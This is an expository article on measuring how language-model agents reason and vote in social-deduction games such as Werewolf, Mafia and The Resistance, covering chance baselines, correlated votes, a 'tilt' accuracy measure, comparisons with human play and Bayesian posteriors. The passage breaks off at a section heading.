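# Evaluating the reasoning and votes of language-model agents in social-deduction games

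## The games and the records they leave

In a social-deduction game, an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority that tries to identify it through talk and votes. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 as a psychology student at Moscow State University. Andrew Plotkin gave it a werewolf theme in 1997, and Mafia and Werewolf are now two names for the same game. Since 2023 researchers have had language models play it against one another, moderated by a program that deals the roles and keeps a log. Researchers can use the log to check every vote and every stated suspicion against the actual roles. It is harder to establish whether an agent reached its vote by working out who was lying or by following a confident player.

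### One round of Werewolf

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used a seven-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three villagers. The werewolves form the minority side and know each other. The other five players form the majority side, or village, and know only their own roles.

A round begins at night. The werewolves choose a player to attack, the guard chooses one to protect, and the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. If the guard has picked the werewolves' target, nobody dies. Otherwise the victim leaves the game and the moderator reveals their role. By day the survivors discuss what has happened and vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and the moderator reveals that player's role too. A tie leads to more speeches and a second vote, and if that is also tied, nobody is eliminated. The village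 wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal or outnumber the other players.

In a seven-player game with two werewolves, the village can lose after one wrong vote. A successful attack on the first night leaves two werewolves against four others. If the village then votes out one of its own, three others remain, and another successful attack makes it two against two, which loses the game for the village.

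House rules vary, and they change what an agent could have known. In the six-player version of Werewolf in *SocialGym*, a suite of 22 games by He, Zhou and Sap (2026), roles stay hidden after death. Players therefore lose the game's firmest evidence, because a revealed role shows whether every earlier claim about that player's side was true.

### The evidence in other games

On the first day of Werewolf, players have little to judge each other by except what they say. He et al. measured the effect of discussion by running the same 270 deals with and without it, using ten models from GPT-5-mini down to the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Without discussion, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The hidden spies in The Resistance gained less, from 59% to 70%, because that game also produces evidence through its missions. A leader proposes a team for a mission, everyone votes on the team, and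 its members then secretly support or sabotage the mission. Sabotage proves that the team included a spy. Avalon is the same game with an Arthurian theme and extra roles.

In Secret Hitler, a president draws three policy cards, secretly discards one and passes two to a chancellor, who enacts one of them. The other players see only the enacted card, so they compare what the president and the chancellor say they held and check both accounts against the known mix of cards in the deck.

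Among Us adds physical evidence. In *AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024), a text version of the game, players do tasks in the 14 rooms of a spaceship and generally perceive only the room they are in. When someone reports a body, the players meet, talk for three rounds and vote. A claim such as "I was in the reactor room" is either right or wrong. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checked such claims against a step-by-step log of positions in a similar game. The best of the three frontier vision-language models it tested was wrong in 15.1% of its checkable statements about places.

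The word games fit the usual definition loosely, since the minority is the side that lacks information. In Chameleon, everyone but one player knows a secret word, and each player gives a clue to it. In Spyfall, everyone but the spy knows a secret location. In Undercover, the minority has a different but related word, and nobody learns at the start which side they are on. In one game that He and colleagues describe, the minority has "microscope" and the others have "telescope". The evidence in all three games is how well a player's words fit the secret.

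### How a language model plays

Each player is a separate conversation with a language model. Whenever a player must act, the program assembles a prompt. The template in *SocialGym* has slots for the player's name, the rules, the goal of the player's role, any secret the role carries (a werewolf's partner, say), the game history, the legal actions and the reply format. The program marks each message as public, visible to one team or private, and fills the history slot only with messages the player is allowed to see, so a villager's prompt never contains the werewolves' conversation at night. The reply must use named fields. If the program cannot parse it, the player does nothing that turn.

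The record of a vote can be as simple as the two fields used in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), "reasoning" followed by "action". Under the same prompt, villagers are to vote for the player most likely to be a werewolf, and werewolves are to vote for their own side's benefit. Therefore, only votes from the villagers' side are attempts to identify a werewolf. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are, and the reasons they state are part of their disguise.

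Other designs leave less text to analyze. In the games of Li and colleagues, the model first produces a structured move, such as a recommendation to execute player 2, and then puts it into words for the other players. It does not put its votes into words, so an analyst has to look for the reason for a vote in the speeches before it.

The prompt may also give agents reasons for their votes. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave players the rules and the events visible to each role, with no advice on strategy. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) included basic human strategy tips and suggestions drawn from earlier games. Chi and colleagues assigned personalities, including a Skeptic who wants solid evidence before voting. If a prompt includes advice to suspect quiet players, a vote against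 a quiet player reveals little about how the model would reason without that advice.

### What a log holds

A full log has most of the following fields.

| Field | Contents | Who sees it during play |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Everything players say by day, in order | All living players |
| Private reasoning | What an agent writes before it speaks or acts | That agent only |
| Vote | The player an agent votes against | Usually everyone, after the count |
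| Justification | The reason an agent writes for its vote | Everyone or nobody else, depending on the design |
| Night actions | Attacks, protections and the seer's checks | The players who took them |
| True roles | The role of every player | Each player sees its own; werewolves also see their partner's |

An agent's private reasoning can be franker than its speech. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) describes a game in which the seer exposed a werewolf named Ginger. The other werewolf, Jackson, wrote privately that it wanted to defend Ginger, which no werewolf could safely admit aloud.

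A game record must show when things were said as well as what was said, because an analyst must know what an agent had read when it voted. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) numbers every public event by game, round and message, and keeps the model's raw reply next to the parsed one. It also stores agents' answers to private probes, questions put to a copy of an agent's context. The true roles must not be used during play. In the experiments of *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), the researchers use them only to score the finished games.

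### Three votes from an invented game

Suppose seven agents play by the rules above. On the first night the werewolves kill Gus, who turns out to have been the guard. Ada, Ben and Cleo are villagers, Eva is the seer, and Dan and Finn are the werewolves.

Dan opens the discussion by claiming to be the seer and reports having checked Ben during the night and found Ben innocent. Eva calls this a lie but does not explain, since a seer who comes forward is likely to be the next victim. Dan replies, with complete assurance, that Eva is a werewolf. Later Dan repeats the claim to be the seer, but now says that the night's check was on Ada. Finn speaks once, to urge caution. The log then shows these three votes:

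| Voter | Vote against | Target's true role | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Dan | Werewolf | "Dan claimed to have checked Ben last night, then claimed to have checked me. The seer gets one check a night and there has been one night. Dan is not the seer." |
| Ben | Finn | Werewolf | "Finn has hardly said a word all day. Quiet players are usually hiding something." |
| Cleo | Eva | Seer | "Dan is certain that Eva is a werewolf. I'm voting with Dan." |

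Eva also votes against Dan, while Dan and Finn vote against Eva. That makes three votes against Eva, two against Dan and one against Finn, so Eva is eliminated. The guard is already dead, so nothing can stop the next attack, and the werewolves win.

Ada's justification has the form of evidence-based inference, which is a belief about roles that follows from the facts of the game and would change if those facts changed. Dan's two reports cannot both be true, a real seer would have little reason to change the story, and a false claim to be the seer most likely comes from a werewolf. If Dan had named Ben both times, this argument would fail and Ada should drop her suspicion.

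Ben reacts to a surface cue, which is a feature of how a player speaks or behaves, such as tone, silence or confidence, that an agent responds to without working out what it implies about roles. Ben doesn't explain why a werewolf would be quieter than a villager in this game. He was right about Finn, but a random vote among the other five players would have had a two-in-five chance of picking a werewolf. Cleo responds to Dan's certainty, which a liar could easily fake, and overlooks that Dan never claimed to have checked Eva.

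Real justifications are often less tidy. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read finished transcripts of Mafia games and name the two mafia players. In one explanation, the model cited both the votes several others had cast against a player and the player's "defensive stance". In another game, it suspected Elliot and River because both kept talking about subtle cues and strategy, but only River was mafia.

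The quality of a justification depends on how the agent gets from the feature it mentions to a player's role, not on the feature alone. In one of the games of Li and colleagues, a speaker argued for executing the sheriff, an elected leader with extra voting weight, because the werewolves had never attacked the sheriff at night. This observation about behaviour bears on the sheriff's role because werewolves choose their victims and have a motive to remove a leader. Vagueness is weak evidence in Werewolf but good evidence in Chameleon, where a player who does not know the word can hardly be precise. An agent may infer a role from a feature without stating the inference, or add the inference afterwards to justify a vote that had another cause.

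### Why winning is a poor measure

The simplest way to score these agents is to count wins. In the invented game, that would give Ada, Ben and Cleo a loss each. If Eva had sounded more certain than Dan, and Cleo had followed Eva instead, Dan would have been voted out by three votes to two, with one for Finn. The village would then have been in a strong position, even though Cleo would still have been following whoever sounded most certain.

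Yuan and colleagues point out that an agent can lose despite coherent reasoning and win despite unsupported claims. Karpov and colleagues add that a loss may come from a wrong belief or from a poor decision by an agent that had correctly identified its opponent. A simulation by Bailis and colleagues shows that villagers can win without any reasoning. Their scripted villagers voted at random and won 1.2% of 100,000 eight-player games. When the seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers automatically believed it, they won every game. This rule worked because the simulation contained no false seers.

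Language models can win in a similar way. In Insider, a group finds a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions and then votes on which player knew the word all along. In the ranking of ten models by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in this game. Its players asked such poor questions that the hidden player usually had to say the word, which revealed who that player was. One agent then made an accusation, the others copied it word for word, and they caught the hidden player in 76% of the games in which the group found the word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so a correct guess exposed nobody, and they caught the hidden player in only 26% of such games.

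An Elo rating has the same weakness because it is fitted to wins and losses, so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A single rating for a game can also hide the difference between two abilities. In The Resistance, He and colleagues rated Qwen2.5-3B at 1050 as a spy but only 603 on the side that has to find the spies.

Small samples also make win rates harder to compare. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, which used the model deepseek-chat, based some comparisons on 80 games in each group and does not treat small differences in win rate as conclusive. For two groups of 80 independent games with win rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way.

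The early studies ran into these limits. Xu and colleagues, working with GPT-3.5 in 2023, scored each of an agent's past moves by whether the agent had won, but acknowledged that winners' moves are not always good. Bailis and colleagues, who matched Gemini 1.5 Pro against GPT-4 over ten games in 2024, wrote that win rates do not explain the skills behind a victory. Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains. *Revac* (2026) describes the agent that won the open division of a social-deduction contest at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its developers also wrote 13 test cases and had another language model grade the agent's explanations for logic and use of evidence. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), evaluators read whole games, including the agents' private beliefs, and judged whether the evidence available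 at the time supported those beliefs. They were instructed not to give a high score merely because the majority side had won.

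## Comparing votes with chance and with human play

The simplest way to score a finished log is to mark each vote as a hit or a miss. A hit is a vote by a majority-side player against a member of the minority side. The share of hits means little on its own, because a player who votes at random also hits some of the time, and quite often in a small game.

### The chance baseline

If n players are alive and m of them belong to the minority side, a villager who votes at random for another player has an m/(n − 1) chance of choosing a minority player. The group can eliminate any of the n players, including that villager, so a random elimination has an m/n chance of removing a minority player.

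With seven living players and two werewolves, a villager voting at random has a 2/6 (33%) chance of naming a werewolf, while the average for the whole group is 2/7 (29%). The group's average is lower because a werewolf has only one partner among the six other players, so its chance is 1/6. Five voters at 2/6 and two at 1/6 average 2/7. An analyst who compared villagers' votes with m/n would therefore overstate their skill by a few percentage points. In five-player Chameleon, with one hidden player, the same mistake would add five points (25% against 20%).

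Both baselines change during a game. In the invented game of the previous section, a villager had a two in five chance of picking a werewolf by guessing at the first vote. If the village had removed Dan and the next night's attack had succeeded, four players would have remained, one of them a werewolf, and the chance would have dropped to one in three. The analyst therefore has to calculate the baseline for each vote separately. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of votes for werewolves from guessing alone.

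### Fifteen hits in thirty votes

Suppose six seven-player games each have two werewolves and no death on the first night. The five village-side players in each game vote once on the first day, for a total of 30 votes, and 15 of those votes are for werewolves. Random guessing would produce about 10, since each guess has a one-in-three chance of picking a werewolf.

If the votes were independent, the number of hits would have a standard deviation of √(30 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 2.6. Random voters would score 15 or more about 4% of the time, so a score of 15 is modest evidence that the agents were doing better than guessing.

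But votes from the same game are not independent, because the voters heard the same speeches and may have followed the same accuser. In the extreme case, the five villagers in a game either all vote correctly or all vote incorrectly. The 30 votes then amount to six observations, and 15 hits correspond to three correct games out of six. Guessing would do at least that well 32% of the time, so the 15 hits would not be evidence of skill.

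Real games lie somewhere in between. If each game supplies k votes and the correlation between two votes in the same game is ρ, the variance of the hit count grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With five votes per game and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and 30 votes carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Analysts can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole games. A program draws games at random from the set, with repetition, recalculates the hit rate, and repeats this many times to see how much the rate varies. Huang and Xiao (2026) computed their margins of error this way in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, with 2,000 draws. The method needs a fair number of games, and six would be too few.

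### Why the minority side needs its own count

Werewolves know who their partners are, so adding their votes to the village's distorts the hit rate. In the SocialGym games, He and colleagues counted 58 votes that GPT-5-mini cast as a werewolf, none of them against its partner. When GPT-5-mini played on the village's side, 77% of its 151 votes went to a werewolf. Pooling the two sets would lower the hit rate to about 56% by counting the votes it cast as a werewolf as mistakes.

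A werewolf may vote against a partner who would be eliminated anyway in order to look innocent. Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its 74 werewolf votes against its own partner, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among five other players. For a model this small, confusion about its role is a more likely explanation than tactics.

Undercover is an exception, because its players don't know at the start which side they are on. A minority player may sincerely look for the odd word until it realizes that its own word is the odd one.

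### Vote accuracy in SocialGym

In August 2026, He and colleagues published an analysis of 2,082 day votes from 270 games of six-player Werewolf. The village side cast about two thirds of these votes. Ten models played a round-robin tournament, each playing the village in 27 games, three against each of the other nine models. A village vote counted as a hit only if it named a living werewolf, so votes for dead players were misses.

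GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did best, casting 77% and 76% of their village votes for a werewolf, compared with about 40% by chance. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance. Qwen3-1.7B cast only 16% of its votes for a werewolf, while random voting would have given 43%. The rule about dead players may explain part of that shortfall, since the chance figure assumes a choice among the living. The werewolves may also have talked these players into voting for each other.

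The stronger models became more accurate as the game went on. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second, and GPT-4o's from 72% to 85%. He and colleagues attribute the rise to the inspections and votes that had accumulated by then. Two of the small models became less accurate, with Gemma3-4B falling from 42% to 16% and Qwen3-4B from 45% to 14%. The second-day figures are based on 19 to 47 votes per model and come from a selected set of games, because a village that votes out one of its own on the first day can lose that night and never reach a second day.

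He et al. made the same comparison in all six of their hidden-role games. The table shows six of the ten models. Players in The Resistance don't vote for a suspect, so its column shows how often a majority-side leader proposed a team without a spy.

| Model | Werewolf | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 99% | 60% | 82% | 27%* | 57% |
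| GPT-4o | 76% | 88% | 64% | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% | 75% | 51% | 37% | 19%* | 20%* |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 72% | 51% | 24%* | 48% | 20%* |
| Gemma3-4B | 36%* | 40%* | 60% | 6%* | 44% | 31%* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16%* | 38%* | 31%* | 20%* | 75% | 19%* |
| Chance | 39–43% | 33–44% | 36–39% | 25% | 25% | 18–26% |

*No reliable advantage over chance.

GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models with a reliable advantage in every game. GPT-5-mini was near-perfect in Undercover but no better than chance in Insider. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded only in Insider because, as noted earlier, its players copied one accusation word for word. A single average over the six games would hide these differences.

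The asterisks depend on confidence intervals that treat every vote as independent, so they overstate how reliably the models beat chance. The main results still hold under a much stricter test that counts each game as a single observation. For GPT-5-mini's 27 Werewolf games, the standard error would then be about 9 percentage points, and 77% would still be four standard errors above chance. Gemma3-27B's 37% in Chameleon, which has no asterisk, would be only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

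In The Resistance, votes to approve a team also test whether players can recognize spies. Players who can should approve clean teams, those without a spy, more often than teams with one. GPT-5-mini approved 96% of clean teams and 73% of teams with a spy. Qwen3-32B approved nearly all teams of both kinds (99% and 97%). Qwen2.5-3B approved clean teams less often than teams with a spy (7% and 22%), which fits its very low rating on the resistance side.

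The village figures for Werewolf include the votes of the seer, who may know for certain that a player is a werewolf. An experiment by He and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters. When they removed discussion, the seers still cast 60% of their votes against werewolves. The other villagers had almost no information to use, and their accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as the 41% expected from random voting.

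Removing discussion also removes the text a model writes before it votes, and writing that text might have helped the model think. To test this, He and colleagues replaced each player's public turn with a private one for reasoning. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion, 30% without it and 22% with private reasoning alone, so the benefit came from what the other players said.

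### A measure of accuracy for whole groups

Hit rates are hard to compare across games of different sizes, or even across the days of one game, because the chance baseline changes. An accuracy of 40% is excellent with 3 opponents among 16 players but unremarkable with 2 among 6. Dividing the hit rate by chance does not solve the problem, because the highest possible ratio also changes. It is 5.3 with 3 opponents among 16 players and only 3 with 2 among 6.

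Huang and Xiao use a measure they call the tilt, written θ. They apply it to eliminations, so their baseline is m/n. If q is the probability that an elimination removes a mafia member, then

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Taking exponentials on both sides gives

q/(1 − q) = e^θ × m/(n − m)

so the tilt multiplies the odds of a hit by e^θ. One can picture a lottery for elimination in which every citizen holds one ticket and every mafia member holds e^θ tickets. At θ = 0 all players hold one ticket and the draw is blind. A positive tilt favors the majority side and a negative tilt the mafia.

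In a game with 3 mafia members among 16 players, the blind probability of a hit is 3/16, or 0.19. With θ = 1, each mafia member holds 2.72 tickets, for a total of 8.15, and the other 13 players hold one each. The probability of a hit is then 8.15/(8.15 + 13), or 0.39. With θ = −1, it is 0.08. After four wrong eliminations and four night kills, 3 mafia members remain among 8 players. The blind probability has doubled to 0.375, and θ = 1 now gives 0.62. A group's hit rate can therefore rise while its edge over chance, measured by θ, stays the same.

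Huang and Xiao estimate the tilt θ from a set of games by choosing the value that makes the observed hits and misses most likely. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln(q) over the hits and ln(1 − q) over the misses. Its slope with respect to θ is the number of hits minus the sum of the q's, so the best estimate is the tilt at which the expected number of hits equals the observed number. If four of ten first-day eliminations in 16-player games remove a mafia member, the best-fitting q is 0.4, which gives odds of 0.667. These are 2.89 times the blind odds of 3/13, so θ is ln(2.89), or 1.06.

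A small tilt has a large effect on who wins because it applies in every round. With blind eliminations, 3 mafia members among 16 players win 57.6% of games. Near that point, each extra 0.1 of tilt raises the majority side's win rate by about 5 percentage points. With 7 mafia members among 100 players, the same increase in tilt raises it by about 8 points. Win rates from groups of different sizes can therefore differ even when the players are equally accurate.

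The tilt reflects the whole group's votes, including the mafia's. Mafia members who coordinate against a citizen can push it below zero even if every citizen votes at random, so a tilt of zero doesn't prove that the citizens lack skill. Huang and Xiao therefore base their conclusions about communication on differences between versions of the game.

### Simultaneous talk, turn-taking and silence

All the players in these games were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, with extended thinking off. The groups had between 8 and 100 players, and the analysis covers 7,416 games. During the day, each player could make one statement of up to 80 words, and then everyone voted at the same time. The next morning, the program published the eliminated player's side and how everyone had voted. After each game, the agents rewrote their private strategy notes and took them into the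 next game, for which roles were dealt again.

Huang and Xiao varied how the players talked. In the broadcast version, all players wrote their statements at once, without seeing anyone else's. In the turn-taking version, they spoke one after another and could read what others had already said that day. In the silent version, they voted without making statements. With one exception, the versions used the same deals of roles, so the comparison is much more precise than one between unrelated games.

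Tilt was higher with broadcasting than with silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size compared, by 0.35 to 1.05. With 5 mafia members among 46 players, the difference was 0.62. Starting from chance, a tilt of that size would raise the probability of a hit on the first day from 11% to 18%. Such gains add up over a long game, and the majority side won 70% of the broadcast games, compared with 29% of the silent ones.

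Turn-taking lost most of this benefit. It scored below broadcasting in seven of the nine combinations and above silence in only three. With 2 mafia members among 16 players, it scored below silence, but that result disappears when Huang and Xiao exclude the games affected by a memory fault. Broadcasting still scores above silence in all nine combinations without those games.

The citizens' own votes follow a similar pattern. Citizens voted for mafia members more often than chance in all nine broadcast settings, about as often as chance in silence, and less often than chance under turn-taking. The shortfall under turn-taking was clear in four settings.

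Huang and Xiao define a landslide as a day on which at least 75% of the ballots go to one player. Landslides were about equally common in the two talking versions, at 13.3% under broadcasting and 13.8% under turn-taking. They hit a mafia member 2.53 times as often as chance under broadcasting, but only 1.08 times as often under turn-taking, where strong agreement among players therefore carried almost no information about who was guilty.

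One reason may be that players focused on whoever spoke first. Under turn-taking, 49% of later statements named the first speaker, compared with 18% under broadcasting, and the group eliminated that player 1.66 times as often as seating alone would predict. The first speaker was usually a citizen. But landslides account for only about two fifths of the accuracy lost under turn-taking. On days without a landslide, the hit rate was 0.82 times chance under turn-taking and 1.06 times chance under broadcasting. Huang and Xiao observed these patterns in finished games and did not test whether the first speaker's position caused the errors.

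More talk did not always help agents identify the mafia. In games with 70 players, agents that read eight random statements a day did worse than silent agents, by 0.47 in tilt. That comparison is based on only one series of 40 successive games for each version.

The notes mattered as much as the form of the discussion. With 3 mafia members among 16 players, broadcasting agents with blank notes had a tilt of 1.36, which corresponds to a first-day hit probability of 0.47. Under the same rules and with the same model, agents carrying notes from 60 earlier broadcast games had a tilt 1.37 lower, which is at chance. Vote accuracy therefore depends on the set-up, including the text in the agents' prompts, and the results for Haiku 4.5 may not carry over to other models.

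### Human play as the standard

Chance is a low bar, and some researchers have compared models with skilled people instead. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the WereBench dataset from more than 80 games of a televised Werewolf series, Panda Kill. For each game, the model takes the position of the most valuable player on the winning side. It receives the public information available to that player at a given moment, then has to vote and name the likely opponents.

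Vote alignment is the share of a model's votes that match the human player's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the highest vote alignment, at 0.782, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.733. GPT-5 reached 0.618 and GPT-5-nano 0.364. With nine players alive, a random vote would match the human's about one time in eight, so even the weak models did better than random voting.

Agents often rank differently on the two scores. DeepSeek-R1 matched the human's vote 64% of the time but scored only 0.434 for identifying opponents. GPT-5-nano scored lower for votes, at 0.364, but higher for opponents, at 0.496. GPT-5 had the best score for opponents, at 0.616, but a middling one for votes. One possible explanation is that a vote needs only one name, which an agent can often get from the direction of the discussion, while listing the opponents requires judging every player.

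Song and colleagues prefer the human vote to the true roles as a standard because a good player sometimes votes deceptively. However, vote alignment mixes different abilities. When the werewolves win, the most valuable player is a werewolf, and a model that matches this player's vote has helped to eliminate a villager. Even a human on the village side may have been wrong, or may have chosen one of two equally good targets. Opponent-role inference is the more useful of the two scores for judging whether agents can work out who is lying.

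Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, compared models with experienced players of Secret Hitler, using human games from an online platform. Bauer restarted each game one round before its end, had a model nominate a chancellor and vote on the proposed government, and checked whether its choices matched the human's. Bauer compared votes only when the model and the human had nominated chancellors with the same role or, in a looser version, the same party.

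In the looser version, a simple rule-based program matched the human votes 86.7% of the time, and a program that voted at random matched them 53.8% of the time. Qwen 3 32B without its thinking mode matched 62.3% of the votes, Llama 3.3 70B (Llama 3.1 70B in the paper's abstract) matched 59.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B matched 45.6%, which is worse than random.

Bauer concludes that language models cannot yet outperform rule-based agents in critical decisions. That is a fair description of these models' agreement scores, but very simple rules can produce high agreement. The rule-based program's liberal players, who are the majority, always vote Yes. Its fascist players, who know who is on their side, vote No unless the proposed government includes one of them. The program does not infer hidden roles, so its 86.7% agreement cannot come from detecting liars.

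On yes-or-no votes, a voter with a fixed habit can agree with someone else most of the time. If humans voted Yes in 85% of the replayed situations, a program that always voted Yes would agree with them in 85%, so an analyst needs the Yes rates alongside the agreement rate. Across whole games, Bauer found that experienced humans voted Yes 53.1% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 69.1% and Gemma 3 12B 94.8%. Gemma therefore rarely used its vote to keep suspects out of power. In late rounds, humans voted Yes 48.5% of the time and Gemma 83.0%.

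Bauer also asked models playing as liberals to name every other player's role after each round. The best, R1 Distill 70B, was right 44.3% of the time, which Bauer compares with 37.5% for random guessing. The random figure assumes guesses in proportion to the roles. The four other players are two liberals, one fascist and Hitler, so the chance of a match is (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)². A fair baseline also has to include the best fixed answer, which is "liberal" every time. Half of the other players are liberals, so that answer would score 50%, higher than all five models in the experiment. The models could also answer "unknown", which counted as wrong, so caution lowered their scores.

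### What a vote above chance leaves open

A hit rate reliably above the right baseline shows that the votes depend on something connected with the hidden roles, but not what that something is. In the invented game, Ben's vote against Finn, who was quiet, counts the same as Ada's vote against Dan, whose story had changed.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) show that agents' votes can become much more accurate without a matching change in what the agents say. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, first by having it imitate the moves of winning players and then by rewarding it for winning. When the model played on the majority side, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 41% to 82% in those games. The share also rose from 38% to 64% in three games it had not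 trained on, so at least some of what it learned carried over to other games.

Over the same training, the share of majority-side speeches that cited specific evidence fell from 22% to 19%. Speeches that called for a vote against a named player rose from 2% to 32%, and near-verbatim copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% to 43%. Between the imitation stage and the end of the main run, seers went from disclosing 35% of their night inspections to 63%, and villagers went from voting unanimously in 35% of rounds to 64%.

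Much of the improvement could therefore come from one informed player sharing information and the others following. Following a seer is often sensible, but a villager who has checked the seer's claim against the record casts the same vote as one who would have followed any confident claim, so the vote alone doesn't show whether the villager reasoned from evidence. Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because with further training it fell back to 24% of speeches while accuracy in the trained games climbed to 91%. The figures for cited evidence come from another language model's labels and cover only what players said aloud.

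The hidden players' mistakes can also raise accuracy. Bauer found that Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B sometimes leaked their private reasoning into the public chat. Voting against a player who has revealed a secret plan takes little skill in detecting lies. In Huang and Xiao's first games, agents found the mafia at three times the chance rate on the first day, partly because citizens usually announced that they were citizens and mafia members usually did not.

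A miss is just as ambiguous. Suppose Dan had claimed both times to have checked Ben. Ada would then have had two players accusing each other and no contradiction to point to. If she had weighed the two accounts carefully and voted against Eva, the log would record a miss, although she had no clear reason at the time to prefer Eva's account.

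## Working out what the evidence implies

Whether a vote is a hit or a miss depends on the true roles, which the voter cannot see. To judge whether the vote was well reasoned, an analyst has to work out what the voter's evidence supported at the time. This is a posterior, the probability of each possible role assignment given the known facts. In a small game, the analyst can calculate it by listing every assignment and crossing out those the facts exclude.

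### Five players and two spies

Consider a loyal player in a simplified five-player game of The Resistance with two spies and two-player missions. The other players are A, B, C and D. The spies could be any of six pairs, and each of these four players belongs to three of them, so each has a 1/2 probability of being a spy.

A and B go on a mission, and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, so the two spies can't be C and D. Then a mission with A and C also fails, so the spies can't be B and D.

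| Known facts | Pairs still possible | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A+B failed | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| A+C failed too | AB, AC, AD, BC | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Suppose the loyal player must now vote for a suspect and picks D because D has been quiet. D is the least likely spy of the four, with a probability of 1/4 compared with 3/4 for A. An analyst can score the vote by how far the target's probability falls below the highest one available. A vote for D scores 1/2, a vote for B or C scores 1/4, and a vote for A scores 0. The score for D stays the same even if D turns out to be a spy, although the vote would then be logged as a hit. Before the first mission, every vote scores 0 because all the suspects are equally likely to be spies.

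The calculation gives D's silence no weight. Silence would deserve some only if spies in these games were quiet more often than loyal players.

A program does this counting easily, but some language models have failed at it. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar puzzle with five players and two spies. Alice and Bob fail a mission, and so do Carol and Dave. Each team must contain a spy, and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, cannot be one. The 8B and 70B versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, failed to rule her out. The sample answer gives every player a 0.5 probability of being a spy, which is wrong only for Eve. Larger models solved the puzzle.

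### When the evidence is talk

A failed mission excludes some role assignments, but a statement rarely does. The analyst has to apply Bayes' rule to a statement by estimating how likely it would be under each assignment, multiplying that assignment's probability by the estimate, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Excluding an assignment is the same as multiplying its probability by zero.

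In the invented Werewolf game, Ada faces five living players: two werewolves, a seer and two villagers. Those roles can be assigned in 30 ways, and Dan is a werewolf in 12 of them, or 2/5. Dan's two incompatible reports show that Dan is not the seer, which removes six assignments. Dan is a werewolf in 12 of the 24 that remain, so the contradiction by itself raises the probability only to 1/2.

The rest of Ada's case depends on how likely villagers and werewolves are to tell such lies. If a villager is a tenth as likely as a werewolf to pose as the seer, the probability that Dan is a werewolf rises to 0.91, and the probability for each of the other four is 0.27. Ben and Cleo are also villagers, so the same probabilities apply from their points of view. Ben's vote against Finn was a hit and Cleo's vote against Eva was a miss, but this evidence gave both votes equally weak support.

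### Turning a transcript into constraints

*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of calculation. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, converts the events and speech in the log into four types of constraint. A separate program, the solver, then applies them to every possible assignment.

| Type | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The night's victim in Mafia was innocent | Fixes one player's role |
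| Phenomenon | A mission received two sabotage cards | Requires at least two evil players on the team |
| Assertion | "I am Percival" | Multiplies the score of assignments that make it true |
| Hypothesis | A hint of suspicion, or a vote | Adds a little to the score of assignments that fit it |

Evidence and phenomena remove assignments. Each remaining assignment a receives the score

S(a) = w^k × (1 + h)

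where k is the number of assertions that are true under a, w is the weight of an assertion, and h is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that fit a. Dividing each score by the total gives the posterior.

The result depends heavily on the weights. In the five-player example, with four pairs left, a hint from B that D is a spy counts as a hypothesis. Its weight, w, is 0.2, which raises D's probability of being a spy from 0.25 to 0.29. If B says flatly that D is a spy, the remark counts as an assertion, with a w of 10,000, and the probability rises above 0.999. The formula doesn't account for the chance that B is a spy.

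Xu, Meng and colleagues' method can also weight a hypothesis by its information gain, the amount of uncertainty it would remove. In the example, accepting that D is a spy would leave one pair, while accepting that A is a spy would leave three. The accusation against D therefore gets nearly five times the weight, even though D is the less likely spy. Information gain measures how much a claim would reveal if true, not how far to trust it. In practice, fixed weights gave nearly the same accuracy.

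### How the solver compared with language models

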